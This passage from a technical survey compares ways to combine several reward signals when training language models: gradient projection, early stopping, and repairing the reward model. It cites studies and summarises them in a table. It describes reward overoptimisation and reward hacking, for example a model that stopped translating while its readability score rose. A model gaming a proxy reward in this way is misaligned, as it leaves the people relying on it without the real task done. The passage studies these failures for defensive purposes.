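In the earlier example with $g_1 = (1, 0)$ and $g_2 = (-2, 2)$, the adjusted gradients are (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 2). With weights of 0.5 each, the first component rises at 0.25 instead of falling at 0.5, and the second rises at 2 instead of 3. With two components, a small enough step along the weighted sum of the adjusted gradients never lowers either component. If the two original gradients point in exactly opposite directions, both adjusted gradients are zero and training stops. That can happen anywhere on a smooth stretch of the Pareto front, so the final trade-off depends on where training started and the path it took.

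Kurin, De Palma and colleagues questioned the need for such methods in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022). They compared several with a plain sum of the losses, trained using standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques. The plain sum matched or beat the more complicated methods in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues suggested that many of these methods had worked mainly as regularisation.

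That comparison predates GRPO and covers separate tasks, so it doesn't settle what works for several rewards on the same response. *ORPG* and *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective*, both from 2026, return to the problem of conflicting gradients in language-model training. Methods for handling these conflicts take extra computation, and they can't protect correctness when the model produces no correct answers, because the correctness reward then has no gradient.

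### Stopping early

A designer can also keep the sum and stop training before it does harm. Neth's two-feature example, where the proxy scores only $x$ and the true value is $x + y$, shows how much this can help. If the optimiser uses up the spare budget before it starts to lower $y$, stopping at that point keeps the gain in $x$ without any loss in $y$.

| Start | Value at the start | Highest value on the way | Value at the end |
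|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6.00 | 4.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |

The best possible state is worth 6.64, so a run that starts from (3, 3) and stops at the right moment achieves nearly all of that. Running to the end from (2, 2) produces a small gain, but stopping earlier would have gained eight times as much.

The proxy keeps rising past the best stopping point, so the designer has to watch something else to decide when to stop. In this example, $y$ starts to fall at that point. In a takeover, accuracy falls, sometimes within five steps and sometimes only after hundreds, so the designer needs to check often and save copies of the model. For a quality that no component measures, someone has to rate samples of the output throughout training.

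Dai and colleagues found a possible warning sign that needs no new ratings. They trained each reward model to predict the next token in its training data as well as the score. A response counts as unsupported if it contains a token that the reward model's prediction rules out. They then compared responses from training with the starting model's. The proxy and the gold model agreed on which was better in 75.9% of cases for supported responses and 58.1% for unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing. In runs with standard methods, the number of unsupported tokens rose sharply as overoptimisation set in.

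Stopping early can also prevent further progress, because a fall in correctness may be temporary, as it was in Liu and colleagues' mathematics runs.

### Replacing the proxy

If a component measures the wrong thing, improving the measure is a more direct fix than changing how the scores are combined. The designer first has to find out what the proxy gets wrong. In the translation experiments, a penalty for writing in the wrong language largely fixed the readability score, but someone had to notice that the model had stopped translating. For a reward model, the natural fix is to collect new ratings of the current model's responses and train the reward model on those as well. The next round of training may then expose different errors.

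Dai and colleagues avoid new ratings by keeping the language model close to what its reward model has seen. Their method gives the lowest possible value to any unsupported token and leaves the other values unchanged. For all three proxy sizes, the gold score kept rising along with the proxy score, while most of the other methods they tested overoptimised. One method that overoptimised was an ensemble that used the lowest of four scores, a rule that had worked better in Coste and colleagues' experiments. Dai and colleagues suggest that all the models in an ensemble can overrate the same unfamiliar response.

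Staying close to the training data doesn't correct errors in it. It may also fail on new kinds of prompt, for which the reward model's training data may contain no good response. The gold standard here was again another model, not people's judgements.

### The methods compared

No experiment has tested all these methods on the same task. Li and colleagues come closest. They tested the sum, the minimum, a floor and a gate on identical data, but not Yuan and colleagues' adaptive weights.

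| Method | What the designer must know or observe | Evidence in its favour | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Exchange rates, or the probability that each component is right | Raised every score when the components rose together | Easy components took over |
| Log-sigmoid sum | The level at which each score is good enough | Can select compromises that no weights select | Same as the plain sum under GRPO when scores are 0 or 1 |
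| Minimum | A common scale for the scores | Llama models kept 55–62% accuracy within 128 tokens | Three of four Qwen runs on mathematics collapsed |
| Gate | Which component is primary, with a reliable check for it | Pass@4 of 0.581 with responses 44% shorter | Llama models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy |
| Thresholds | An acceptable level for each constrained component | Llama models kept over 60% accuracy with a brevity floor | All four Qwen runs on mathematics collapsed |
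| Adaptive weights | Each component's average, spread and recent progress | Accuracy of 60.7%, compared with 37.5% for fixed weights | Format fell from 94.4 to 70.2 |
| Gradient projection | A separate gradient for each component | Avoids lowering either of two components on a small step | A well-regularised plain sum did as well or better |
| Stopping early | A better measure of the true objective, taken often | Keeps most of the value in Neth's example | Can stop during a temporary dip |
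| Replacing the proxy | Examples of what the proxy gets wrong | A language penalty largely repaired the translation reward | The new proxy can have errors of its own |
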